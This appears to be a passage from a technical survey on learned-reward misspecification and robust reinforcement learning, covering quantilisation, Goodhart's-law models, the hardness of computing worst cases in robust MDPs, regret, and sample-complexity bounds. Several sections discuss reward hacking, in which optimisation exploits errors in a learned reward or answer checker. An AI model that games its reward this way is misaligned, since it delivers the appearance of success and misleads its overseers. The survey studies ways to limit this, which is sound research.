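Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation in 2015. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by the learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

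The quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the coverage ratio is at most 1/q. If the learned reward omits some harm, which can be large but never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. In the rare-error example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 would produce bad outputs 1% of the time, compared with 96% for exponential reweighting at β = 10.

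Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden harm earns a higher learned reward. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, the best strategy raises the actions with the highest learned reward to that limit and drops the rest.

*When to use quantilization* combines these results into a guarantee on the true reward:

average true reward ≥ (average learned reward of the top fraction q) − k/q

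where k is the expected hidden cost of the trusted distribution. Suppose that learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under that distribution, and that k = 0.005. The guarantee is 0.495 for pure imitation, rises to 0.90 at q = 0.1, and is back to 0.495 at q = 0.01.

The result assumes that hidden effects are always harmful. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantiliser might discard the actions whose hidden benefits made the trusted distribution safe, and only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited in size, full maximisation may have the better guarantee.

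The designer also has to know k. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, but raises the question of how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk is acceptable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to reinforcement learning and leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold.

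The guarantee weakens when decisions are repeated. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that makes 20 choices in a row can make a particular sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The guarantee is then useless against harms that only a whole sequence of actions can cause.

### Small policy sets

Another option is to use the learned reward only to produce a short list of policies, such as ten checkpoints from training. The unhackability theorem does not apply to a finite list, but a particular learned reward may still rank the policies on it wrongly. If the list is short enough, the designer may be able to measure the true reward of every policy on it. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

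All these limits require information that the learned reward cannot supply, such as an angle, some true scores or the hidden harm under a trusted distribution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that controlling reward hacking when training against a fixed, imperfect answer checker requires information about correctness from outside the checker.

### How much a reversal matters

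Critics reply that the theorems prove only that a reversal exists, and that training may never encounter it or the loss may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts policies with a low learned return and a high true return, which training is unlikely to find. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which will probably not solve climate change along the way.

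The three-action example supports the critics. A policy that maximises the learned reward always takes action 1, which is also the best action under the true reward. Only mixtures produce reversals, and choosing such a mixture over action 2 lowers the true reward by less than 1/3. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this learned reward is not hackable, because its optimal policy is at least as good as any reference policy. The guarantee that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove for repaired rewards rules out hacking only in this weaker sense.

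How much harm optimisation can do depends largely on how common very large errors in the learned reward are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and optimisation as selecting outputs whose learned reward exceeds a rising threshold. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, further optimisation can become useless or harmful.

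Their analysis assumes that errors are independent of the true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed and the true reward varies more, the average true reward of outputs whose learned reward exceeds a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If their variances are 2 and 1 and they are uncorrelated, this average rises about two-thirds as fast as the threshold. Among these high-scoring outputs, however, the correlation between learned and true reward approaches zero. In another case, heavy-tailed errors are largest where the true reward is smallest, and optimisation drives the true reward down to its minimum.

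A designer rarely knows which case applies, because the largest errors may be on outputs that rarely occur in the data. The theorems are therefore a good reason to reject any promise that a learned reward is safe under unlimited optimisation. They do not determine how strict the limit should be, because that depends on how large the errors are and how easily training reaches them.

The four views differ on five questions. One is computation, particularly whether anyone can find the worst case when the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Another is how much data a robust policy needs, and whether the data must cover everything the policy might do. Researchers also disagree about whether the usual KL penalty is enough to prevent overoptimisation. It is also unclear whether policies and rewards trained against known attacks can withstand new ones. Finally, every form of caution gives up some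 performance when the learned reward or the nominal model was right, and the views differ on how much is worth giving up.

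## Can the worst case be computed?

To give a worst-case guarantee, a designer has to find a policy's lowest return over the uncertainty set, and then find the policy whose lowest return is highest. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the reward or the dynamics are uncertain. If the dynamics are known and only the reward is uncertain, this is usually not much harder than ordinary planning. When the dynamics are uncertain, nobody has a fast general way to find even the worst case of one fixed policy, unless the uncertainty set has a special structure.

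### Uncertain rewards

Suppose the dynamics are known and the true reward is one of K candidates. Return is linear in the occupancy measure μ, so Grand-Clément can write the whole problem as

maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) for every candidate i

where μ may be any occupancy measure that the dynamics allow. The conditions that define those measures are linear too, so this is a linear program, for which fast and reliable software exists. Each extra candidate reward adds one inequality.

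The earlier example with outcomes A, B and C and two candidate rewards is a linear program of this kind. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three outcomes. Candidate 1 gives t ≤ a − b and candidate 2 gives t ≤ b − c. Outcome C never helps, so c = 0, and t is largest when a − b = b. The solution is a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, with t = 1/3. This matches the pessimistic policy found before.

The set of rewards can also be infinite. If linear inequalities define it, duality turns the adversary's minimisation into a maximisation, and the result is again a linear program. Many other convex sets lead to convex programs. None of these methods requires a rectangular set, so the reward error in one state can depend on the errors in others.

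Without rectangularity, however, the best policy can depend on where the system starts. In a small example by Grand-Clément, only the first step counts, and an unknown number u between 0 and 1 affects the rewards in two states. In state 1, the better action gives a reward of 1 − u. In state 2, the policy can choose a certain reward of 0 or an uncertain reward of 2u − 1. If the system always starts in state 2, the policy should choose the certain 0, because the other reward is −1 when u is 0. If a coin flip decides the starting state, always choosing the certain 0 guarantees an average of only 0, because the reward in state 1 is also 0 when u is 1. Choosing the uncertain reward half the time guarantees 0.25, because a low u lowers the reward in state 2 but raises it in state 1. The linear program can account for this because its conditions include the starting probabilities, whereas a Bellman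 equation can't because it treats each state separately.

### Why uncertain dynamics are harder

Consider a state that pays 1 per step, where at each step the system stays with probability p and otherwise leaves for good. Its return is 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.9, this is 1 for p = 0 and 10 for p = 1, but only 1.82 for p = 0.5. The return is no longer linear in the uncertain quantity, p, so the linear program cannot be used.

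Nonlinearity only partly explains why the worst case is hard to compute. The policy's action probabilities enter the return in much the same way as the transition probabilities, yet finding the best policy for known dynamics is easy. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the fact that a policy's action in each state can be chosen independently, whereas a general uncertainty set links the adversary's choices across states.

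An s-rectangular set removes those ties. For a fixed policy, the adversary then faces its own Markov decision process, with the same states, the permitted transition probabilities as actions, and the original reward negated. Finding the worst case becomes an ordinary planning problem, provided the adversary's choice within each state is easy to compute.

For general sets, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that evaluating one policy can be NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all cases of such a problem in polynomial time. Grand-Clément presents a proof that turns a puzzle about round trips, the Hamiltonian cycle problem, into a worst-case evaluation:

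1. Take n cities and a list of one-way roads. It is NP-hard to decide whether some round trip along these roads visits every city exactly once.
2. Make each city a state. There is only one action, so the policy has nothing to decide. A traveller starts in the home city and receives 1 for every step spent there and 0 elsewhere.
3. Let the adversary choose the probability of taking each road. The probabilities out of each city sum to 1, as they must. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities into each city to sum to 1.
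4. The adversary wants the traveller at home as rarely as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities limits the average time between visits home to n steps. Because γᵗ is a convex function of t, a fixed time between visits gives a lower return than a random time with the same average. The return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ).
5. The adversary reaches this limit only if the traveller always gets home after exactly n steps, which is possible only if a round trip through every city exists.

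With ten cities and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 1.54 if there is such a trip and higher if there is none, so computing the worst case would solve the puzzle. The problem is hard because the condition on incoming probabilities links all the cities. Without that condition, the set is rectangular, and the adversary can send the traveller around a loop that avoids home, if the roads contain one.

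NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical uncertainty sets are easier. If every uncertain transition depends on one or two physical parameters, such as mass and friction, an engineer can evaluate a fixed policy on a fine grid of values. But ten values for each of twenty parameters would require 10²⁰ evaluations.

Computing the worst case can be hard even for an s-rectangular set when both the reward and the dynamics are uncertain. If the reward depends on the next state, the expected reward of a step multiplies an uncertain reward by an uncertain probability. Grand-Clément shows, with a proof ChatGPT helped find, that evaluating even one policy is then NP-hard in general. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this product doesn't arise, and the problem remains tractable for convex s-rectangular sets.

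### A shared budget of deviations

Rectangular uncertainty sets allow every state to take its worst-case parameters at the same time. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a milder adversary that can change the parameters of at most D states. If each of 100 states deviates from the nominal model independently with probability 5%, the paper's bound gives at least a 99% probability that no more than 13 states deviate. A policy that withstands any 13 deviations is therefore very likely to be safe, even if it could not withstand 100.

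This small change makes the problem NP-hard, even if each state has only a line segment of possible parameters. The adversary must choose which states to change within its budget, and the damage from changing one state depends on which others it changes. Mannor and colleagues prove this by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that touches every link in a network. They also show that if only the rewards can deviate, the problem with the same budget can be solved in polynomial time.

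A different version of the budget is tractable for uncertain dynamics as well. The adversary now decides at each step whether to deviate, and the decision maker sees each deviation after it happens, as a helicopter pilot would notice a storm. The remaining budget d then becomes part of the state. Working backwards from the last step, the value of a state with d deviations left is

v(s, d) = max over a of min{ nominal outcome with d left, worst permitted outcome with d − 1 left }

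In this version, D limits the number of steps with deviations, not the number of states. A fault that is always present in one state would use up one unit of D on every visit, so this version suits occasional, visible disturbances better than a permanent error in the nominal model. Neither version suits a robot that is heavier than expected, because the extra weight alone changes the dynamics of every state.

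### Policies that remember

In ordinary planning, the best policy can ignore the past, but when the dynamics are uncertain, past transitions carry information about the environment. In Grand-Clément's version of the example with G and B, where p is either 0 or 1, remembering the first outcome raised the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29 at γ = 0.9.

The random first choice is worth 0.9 × ½ = 0.45. From step 3 onwards the policy always reaches G, which adds γ³/(1 − γ²) = 3.84. The total is only 0.45 less than the 4.74 the policy could earn if p were known from the start.

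For s-rectangular sets that are not convex, like this one, the robust Bellman equation still finds the best memoryless policy, but it cannot find the history-dependent policy that performs better.

Memory makes the search for a policy much larger. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards after step 66 total less than 0.01, so a nearly optimal policy can stop using its memory by then. But with two actions and two outcomes at each of 33 visits to the neutral state, there are still about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible histories. In this example it is clear that only the first outcome matters, but in a general problem nobody knows in advance which parts of the history to keep.

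A policy may also need memory when the reward is uncertain, if it observes the rewards it earns. Suppose one of two actions pays 1 per step, the other pays 0, and the policy does not know which is which. At γ = 0.9, choosing at random forever guarantees an expected return of 5, while trying one action at random and then keeping the better one guarantees 9.5. A policy trained on a learned reward usually cannot do this, because it never observes the true reward.

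### Is there a better shape than a rectangle?

A rectangular set that contains all the plausible environments usually contains many implausible ones. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball of environments around the nominal model with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The ball's share of that set's volume shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. For an ordinary ball in a cube, the share is 79% in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. Most of the cube's volume lies near its corners, where many parameters are far from their nominal values at once. Volume does not measure lost return, though, because a large corner does no harm if the policy performs well there.

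*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that, in general, essentially no uncertainty set that links states allows a Bellman equation. The robust Bellman equation minimises separately in each state, so its answer is correct for a linked set only if a single member of the set is the worst one for every state at once. The paper shows that only rectangular sets have this property for all possible rewards.

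A Bellman equation does work for some linked sets if the reward doesn't depend on the next state. In an r-rectangular set, for example, every transition distribution is a mixture, with known weights, of r underlying distributions that the adversary chooses separately, so states that share an underlying distribution change together. But Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that whenever a Bellman equation works for such a set, some rectangular set gives the same worst-case returns, so linking the states doesn't make the guarantee any less cautious.

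Other methods do not need a Bellman equation. Kumar and colleagues study sets in which a single budget β limits the combined change in all transition probabilities. Each way of dividing β among the state-action pairs gives an sa-rectangular set, and the full set is the union of these. In the worst case within each sa-rectangular set, the adversary moves probability towards low-value states in the same pattern for every state-action pair, and only the amount varies. The search therefore covers one pattern and one list of amounts instead of a complete table of transition probabilities.

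In experiments, Kumar and colleagues' algorithms for evaluating a fixed policy did much better than brute force. The hardness proof of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem does not cover these sets, because it needs many separate linear conditions and a ball has only one limit. This leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and Kumar and colleagues call the problem "potentially tractable". They also assume that β is too small to make any probability negative, which is awkward for models where many transitions have probability zero.

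### Exact algorithms for rectangular sets

For rectangular sets, robust value iteration can approximate the answer to any accuracy, but higher accuracy takes more rounds. Robust policy iteration can find the exact answer. It computes the worst-case values of the current policy, switches to actions that do better under those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Several papers in 2026 determined how long robust policy iteration takes for important kinds of sa-rectangular sets.

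*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor when the uncertainty set lets each transition probability vary by up to a given amount. This means the number of arithmetic operations is at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the probabilities have. An earlier paper had claimed a polynomial bound by translating the problem into a turn-based game between two players. Asadi and colleagues point out that this translation needs a separate action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

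*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers all sa-rectangular uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities. For these sets, a linear program finds the worst case of any fixed policy in polynomial time, and robust policy iteration also runs in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed.

Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, go further and express the complete problem as one linear program. Writing the robust Bellman equation directly as inequalities can produce a nonconvex problem, so they instead encode a limited number of successive policy iteration steps as linear conditions. The solutions give the exact worst-case value and all the optimal memoryless policies. Zhong and Ye also prove strongly polynomial bounds for several more kinds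 of set, including those that give each probability its own interval and those that limit how much probability the adversary can move between states, weighted by distance.

These results have limits, and Zhong and Ye explain why each will be hard to remove:

- The discount factor is fixed. The running time may grow with 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A polynomial-size linear program that worked for any discount factor would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game, in polynomial time, which they describe as a longstanding open problem.
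- The strongly polynomial bounds cover particular kinds of set. A bound for every set that linear inequalities define would provide a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming itself, which is also an open problem.
- The sets are sa-rectangular. With s-rectangular sets, the exact solution can be irrational even when all the inputs are simple fractions, so no linear program with rational coefficients can return it.

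Grand-Clément illustrates the last point with a two-state example where γ = 0.5 and the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The irrational probability matters little in practice, because value iteration can compute it to as many decimal places as a designer needs. The discount factor is a more serious restriction for tasks with long horizons.

### Worst-case regret

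Maximizing worst-case return often produces a policy suited mainly to environments in which no policy can do well. An alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, the largest gap in any environment between the policy's return and that of the best policy for that environment.

Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. Certifying that a given policy's regret is below some limit is also hard. The favourable results for worst-case return therefore do not extend to regret.

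Rectangularity no longer helps because the adversary now maximises the difference between two returns. Lowering a transition probability may reduce the policy's return, but it may reduce the competing policy's return just as much. If both policies use the same uncertain transition, the adversary has to account for both effects and cannot choose the probabilities one state at a time.

An example from Engelen and colleagues has only one uncertain transition. At γ = 0.5, the system moves from the start to state c with probability x, and otherwise to a state worth 2. Under policy 1 the system returns from c to the start, whereas under policy 2 state c is worth nothing. The two returns are

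policy 1: (1 − x)/(1 − x/4)  policy 2: 1 − x

Both policies earn 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, which is the worst case for each. The gap between them is therefore zero at both ends, and it reaches its maximum of 0.072 at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. For a fixed policy and a rectangular set defined by linear inequalities, some corner of the set always attains the worst-case return. The highest regret can occur away from the corners, so checking only the corners can miss the worst environment.

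Their proof that certification is hard uses the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The adversary sets a separate copy of a variable for each place it appears in the formula, which a rectangular set allows. One policy tests whether the copies make every clause true, and the other tests whether the copies of a randomly chosen variable agree. The rewards are chosen so that the gap between the policies reaches its maximum only if both tests always succeed, which requires a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula. Comparing the policies therefore links the adversary's choices in different states, which rectangularity had made independent.

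Engelen and colleagues also offer a practical method without a guarantee of optimality. It divides the uncertainty set into cells, computes a policy for each cell and keeps a small portfolio of policies with different strengths. After deployment, a selection rule picks among them as evidence accumulates. In their example of an actuator with unknown slip, the best single setting has a worst-case regret of 1/4, and a portfolio of three settings reduces this to 1/16. The 1/16 figure assumes that the rule picks the best policy in the portfolio, and excludes losses incurred before that policy is identified.

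Worst-case regret is again hard to minimise because the dynamics are uncertain. If the dynamics are known and there are finitely many candidate rewards, the best return under each candidate is a fixed number, so the problem is another linear program.

### Neural networks and language models

For neural network policies, designers replace the exact minimisation with a trained adversary or gradient descent. If either method finds an environment where the policy earns a return of 5, the worst-case return is at most 5, but it could be much lower in an environment the method missed. Both methods therefore give an upper bound on the worst-case return, but a guarantee needs a lower bound.

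Convergence theorems for robust policy gradient methods do not close this gap. Kumar and colleagues cite one for general uncertainty sets, in which the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to come within ε of the best guarantee. But the theorem assumes that the method has access at every step to dynamics that are nearly the worst for the current policy, and finding those dynamics can be NP-hard.

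In small problems, a rectangular uncertainty set that contains the real one gives a lower bound on a policy's worst-case value. For the equal mixture of actions in the example with G and B, with p between 0.1 and 0.9, a search gives an upper bound of 2.37 and the enlarged rectangular set gives a lower bound of 0.47. The upper bound is exact in this case, so a designer who knew only the lower bound would greatly underrate the policy. For large neural networks, even the rectangular calculation is usually infeasible.

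Uncertainty about a language model's reward is different, because the average reward is still linear in the probabilities of the responses. But the linear program would need a variable for every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Designers therefore have to train on samples, and finding the best policy is as hard as ordinary training.

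The adversary's problem can remain simple. To find the worst case of a fixed policy over five reward models, a designer samples responses from the policy, averages each model's scores and takes the lowest average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 samples determine each average to within about 0.02. In training against the worst of the five, the adversary chooses five weights, because by duality it can commit to a weighted average of the rewards before the policy responds.

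Rare responses become a problem again when the set of rewards is larger. The formula for the worst case over all rewards with a given correlation depends on the chi-squared divergence, which is hard to estimate from samples. For example, if the probability of a kind of response rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, this adds about 1 to the divergence, but a sample of several hundred responses may well contain none of that kind.

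## How much data does a robust policy need?

The algorithms for rectangular uncertainty sets start from a nominal model, which a designer usually has to estimate from observed transitions. Errors in the estimate affect the policy. The number of transitions needed depends on the uncertainty set and on how the designer can collect data. Nearly all the results assume that the dynamics are uncertain and the reward is known.

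With a simulator, which theorists call a generative model, the learner can pick any state and action and sample the next state any number of times. A fixed dataset contains only transitions that some earlier policy produced, and the learner cannot collect more. In live interaction, the learner tries its own policies, but every episode begins in the usual starting state, so it sees other states only if it can reach them. In each case the data come from the nominal environment, while the designer wants a high worst-case return over a set of environments around it.

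### Bounds for simulators

A sample-complexity bound gives the number of transitions needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. For simulators it usually has the form

samples = F × (number of states) × (number of actions) / ε²

where F depends on the discount factor and the uncertainty set. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, as with any average. An upper bound means that some algorithm succeeds with that many samples, and a lower bound means that no algorithm can succeed on every problem with fewer. Both omit constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparing problems but not for planning a budget.

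Most of the upper bounds come from an algorithm that draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model, and runs robust value iteration on an uncertainty set around that model. It needs no samples from the worst-case environment, because duality expresses the worst case in terms of the nominal probabilities, as in the KL dual.

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds for uncertainty sets that limit either the total variation distance, which is the total probability moved, or the chi-squared divergence. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds bounds for KL sets and reports a sharper chi-squared bound. In the table, h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, σ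 is the radius of the set, and p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the last two columns use γ = 0.99, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.01.

| Uncertainty set | F in the upper bound | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary reinforcement learning) | h³ | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total variation | h² · min(h, 1/σ) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
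| Chi-squared | h³ · (1 + h · max(σ, √σ)) | 72 million | 51 million |
| KL, radius below 1 | h³ · (1 + √σ/p + h · √σ) | 142 million | 82 million |

Robustness can therefore cut the data needed for learning by a factor of fifty or increase it dozens of times. The same radius allows different changes in different rows, but a weak adversary isn't the reason the total-variation set needs less data. If a bad outcome has a nominal probability of 0.1, a radius of 0.5 lets the adversary raise this to 0.6 under total variation, to just under 0.5 under KL, and to 0.31 under chi-squared.

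### Why total variation can need fewer samples

The total-variation adversary is so strong that it makes all states similar in value. Let d be the gap between the guaranteed values of the best and worst states. From any state, the adversary can send σ of the probability to the worst one. One step earns at most 1, and at most 1 − σ of the gap survives it, so

d ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ) · d, which gives d ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ))

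At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the gap is at most about 2, compared with up to 100 in ordinary reinforcement learning. An error in a transition probability matters little when the possible next states have almost the same value. Up to constants, F is h² times the largest possible gap, which gives 100² × 100 = 1,000,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 100² × 2 = 20,000 for the robust case.

The saving depends on using the same ε for both problems. An error of 1 is 1% of the largest gap in the ordinary problem but 50% of the largest gap in the robust one. If the designer wanted an error of 1% of the largest gap in each problem, ε would be 1 in the ordinary problem and 0.02 in the robust one. By the same formulas, the robust policy would then need fifty times as many samples.

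Chi-squared and KL adversaries do not flatten values this way, because they cannot send the system to a state that has zero probability under the nominal model. A state that is certain to lead to high rewards therefore keeps its full value, and the gap can stay close to 100.

### Rare transitions and KL sets

With KL sets, a transition too rare to appear in the data can also dominate the worst case. Suppose an action leads to disaster once in 10,000 tries. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can raise that probability to about 8.6%. A learner that draws 1,000 next states for this action has a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster. Its estimated nominal model would then give the disaster zero probability, which the adversary could not raise. Under total variation, the same omission would change the worst-case average by at most 0.0001 times the gap in value between the best and worst next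 states.

Wang and colleagues prove that some dependence on p is unavoidable. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, with p equal to one in a million, any algorithm needs F to be at least about 2.5 billion. Their upper bound is about 700 billion, so the exact requirement is still unknown, but they have narrowed the range considerably. The best earlier upper bound was h⁴/p, or 10 billion for the case in the table, and some older ones grew as e^h, which is more than 10⁴³ at this discount factor.

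When the radius is below both p and (1 − γ)², KL robustness needs no more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from constants and logarithms. Once the radius reaches log(1/p), which is 4.6 for p = 0.01, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The learner then only has to discover which next states are possible, not their exact probabilities. This takes about 1/p samples per state-action pair whatever the value of ε, or about 100 for p = 0.01. But a designer who chose such a large radius to save data would get an extremely cautious policy, optimized as if the worst possible next state always occurred.

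### Live interaction and support shift

A simulator lets the learner practise in states that it would rarely or never reach by itself. Without a simulator, the learner may get no data about the states that determine its worst-case return. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem support shift and proves that it makes efficient learning impossible in general.

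The hard instance has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the system never leaves it. If the uncertainty set lets the adversary move 0.1 of the probability, then in the worst case the system falls into the bad state with probability 0.1 after the first step. In the bad state, one action returns the system to the good state with nominal probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

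The wrong choice lowers the worst-case return by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Since training never visits the bad state, a million episodes contain no more information about this choice than one. The learner can only guess, so it falls short by an average of 0.04 or more under at least one of the two possible assignments of the actions. With a simulator, it could start in the bad state and try both actions. The problem doesn't arise in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a state that the system never reaches cannot affect the return.

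Giving the learner a tiny chance of reaching the bad state during training does not help much. If that chance were 2⁻³⁰ per episode, the learner would need about a billion episodes, on average, to see the state once.

Lu and colleagues restore efficient learning under total variation by assuming that the best guaranteed return is zero in some state, such as when a robot has fallen and cannot get up. The adversary does the most damage by sending the probability it controls to that state, and the learner needs no data about the state because no action there is better than any other. The hard instance violates the assumption because the right action leads out of the bad state.

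Their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore. In episodes of H steps, it needs on the order of

H² · min(H, 1/σ) × (number of states) × (number of actions) / ε²

episodes. This matches the simulator bound for total variation, with H in place of the effective horizon.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, explain why the assumption works. It ensures that every state in which decisions matter is at most as likely to follow a given action in the worst case as in training. A state that is rare in training then remains rare in the worst case. This argument fails for KL and chi-squared sets, so they use a more general condition based on the supremal visitation ratio:

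C = largest value of (probability of a state in the worst case) / (probability of that state in training)

The maximum is over all policies, steps and states. C resembles the coverage ratio for learned rewards, except that the numerator comes from the worst-case environment instead of an optimised policy. For total variation, chi-squared and KL sets, He and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over K episodes grows as √(C · K), and that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on C and K. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to C. In the hard instance C is infinite. In their six-state simulation, the learned policy fell further short of the best robust policy as C increased.

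*ORVIT*, by Ghosh, Atia and Wang, reports bounds without C. For chi-squared sets, it states that its algorithm needs about H⁵ · (1 + σ) × (number of states) × (number of actions) / ε² samples, with no condition on visits. Its KL bound includes a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for episodes of ten steps.

The chi-squared bound is hard to reconcile with a simple example. Suppose an episode begins with up to twenty fair coin flips. Heads leads to a state with high rewards for the rest of the episode, and tails leads to the next flip. After twenty tails, the learner must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. A chi-squared adversary with a radius of 1 can make every flip come up tails, so the worst case always reaches that choice, while training reaches it about once in a million episodes. Each additional flip doubles the number of episodes needed to learn which action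 is better, but the stated bound grows only polynomially with episode length. Unless the theorem has a further condition that excludes this example, the dependence on C seems unavoidable.

### Coverage in fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot explore at all, so the data must already include what a robust policy needs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it can be enough for the data to cover the behaviour of the best policy in the nominal environment. For a robust policy, the data also have to cover the situations into which the adversary can push it. One way to express this condition is to require that

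C_rob = max over P in the set, and over (s, a), of μ_P(s, a) / μ₀(s, a)

is finite and not too large. Here μ_P is the occupancy measure of the best robust policy in environment P, and μ₀ is that of the data. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) uses a version that caps the numerator, so that frequently visited pairs do not inflate the ratio.

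The two conditions differ for recordings of skilled drivers on dry roads, which may cover everything the best policy does on dry roads but contain almost no skids. If skids make up one step in ten in the worst environment and one in a thousand in the data, the ratio is 100. Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Blanchet and colleagues in which the number of samples required is proportional to a coefficient of this kind. The result does not require the data to cover bad policies as well, although some other methods do.

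Algorithms for fixed datasets are usually pessimistic in two ways. They take the worst case over the uncertainty set and subtract a penalty where there are few samples. The penalty cannot replace missing data. If the data include none of the actions available in a skid, all of them look equally bad. A designer also cannot verify the condition from the dataset alone, because it depends on the best robust policy, which the learner is still trying to find.

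### Long-run averages

Discounting suits some tasks but not a controller that runs indefinitely. Results from 2026 on the average reward per step complicate the finding that total variation reduces the data needed for learning.

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for simulators and total-variation sets. Their bounds use the bias span, which measures how much total reward can depend on the starting state once the long-run average is subtracted. Let H₀ be the span in the nominal problem and H_σ the span in the robust problem. Ordinary learning needs F = H₀. For a robust policy,

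F = min(H₀, H_σ) if ε is above about σH₀

F = min(H₀, H_σ) + σ · H_σ² if ε is below about σH₀

The first case is easy because the best guaranteed average is at most σH₀ below the best nominal average. If the designer can tolerate an error that large, a policy trained for the nominal environment is good enough. If the error must be smaller, a robust policy can need much more data. With σ = 0.1 and both spans equal to 100, F is 100 for an ordinary policy and 1,100 for a robust one.

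The conflict with the discounted results is smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues allow the adversary's radius to be smaller than σ for some state-action pairs. If the radius is σ everywhere, the argument that kept the gap between states small also limits H_σ to 1/σ, so the extra term σ · H_σ² is at most H_σ. Spans of 100 at σ = 0.1 are possible only if the adversary is weaker in some places, so giving the adversary less power can increase the amount of data needed. A radius that varies in this way is realistic, since a designer may trust the model of a robot's arm more than the model of the floor.

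These bounds assume that every policy, in every environment in the set, eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker condition and cover KL, total-variation and Wasserstein sets, including s-rectangular ones. Their upper bound for learning a policy is proportional to H_σ²/p², so the rarest transition affects the bound even under total variation. They do not prove a matching lower bound on the number of samples, so this factor may come from their method of proof.

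### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot with a camera. The alternative is function approximation, where a model with a limited number of parameters estimates the value of every state. Robustness makes this harder because taking the minimum over environments is nonlinear, so a class of functions that represents ordinary values well may not be able to represent robust values.

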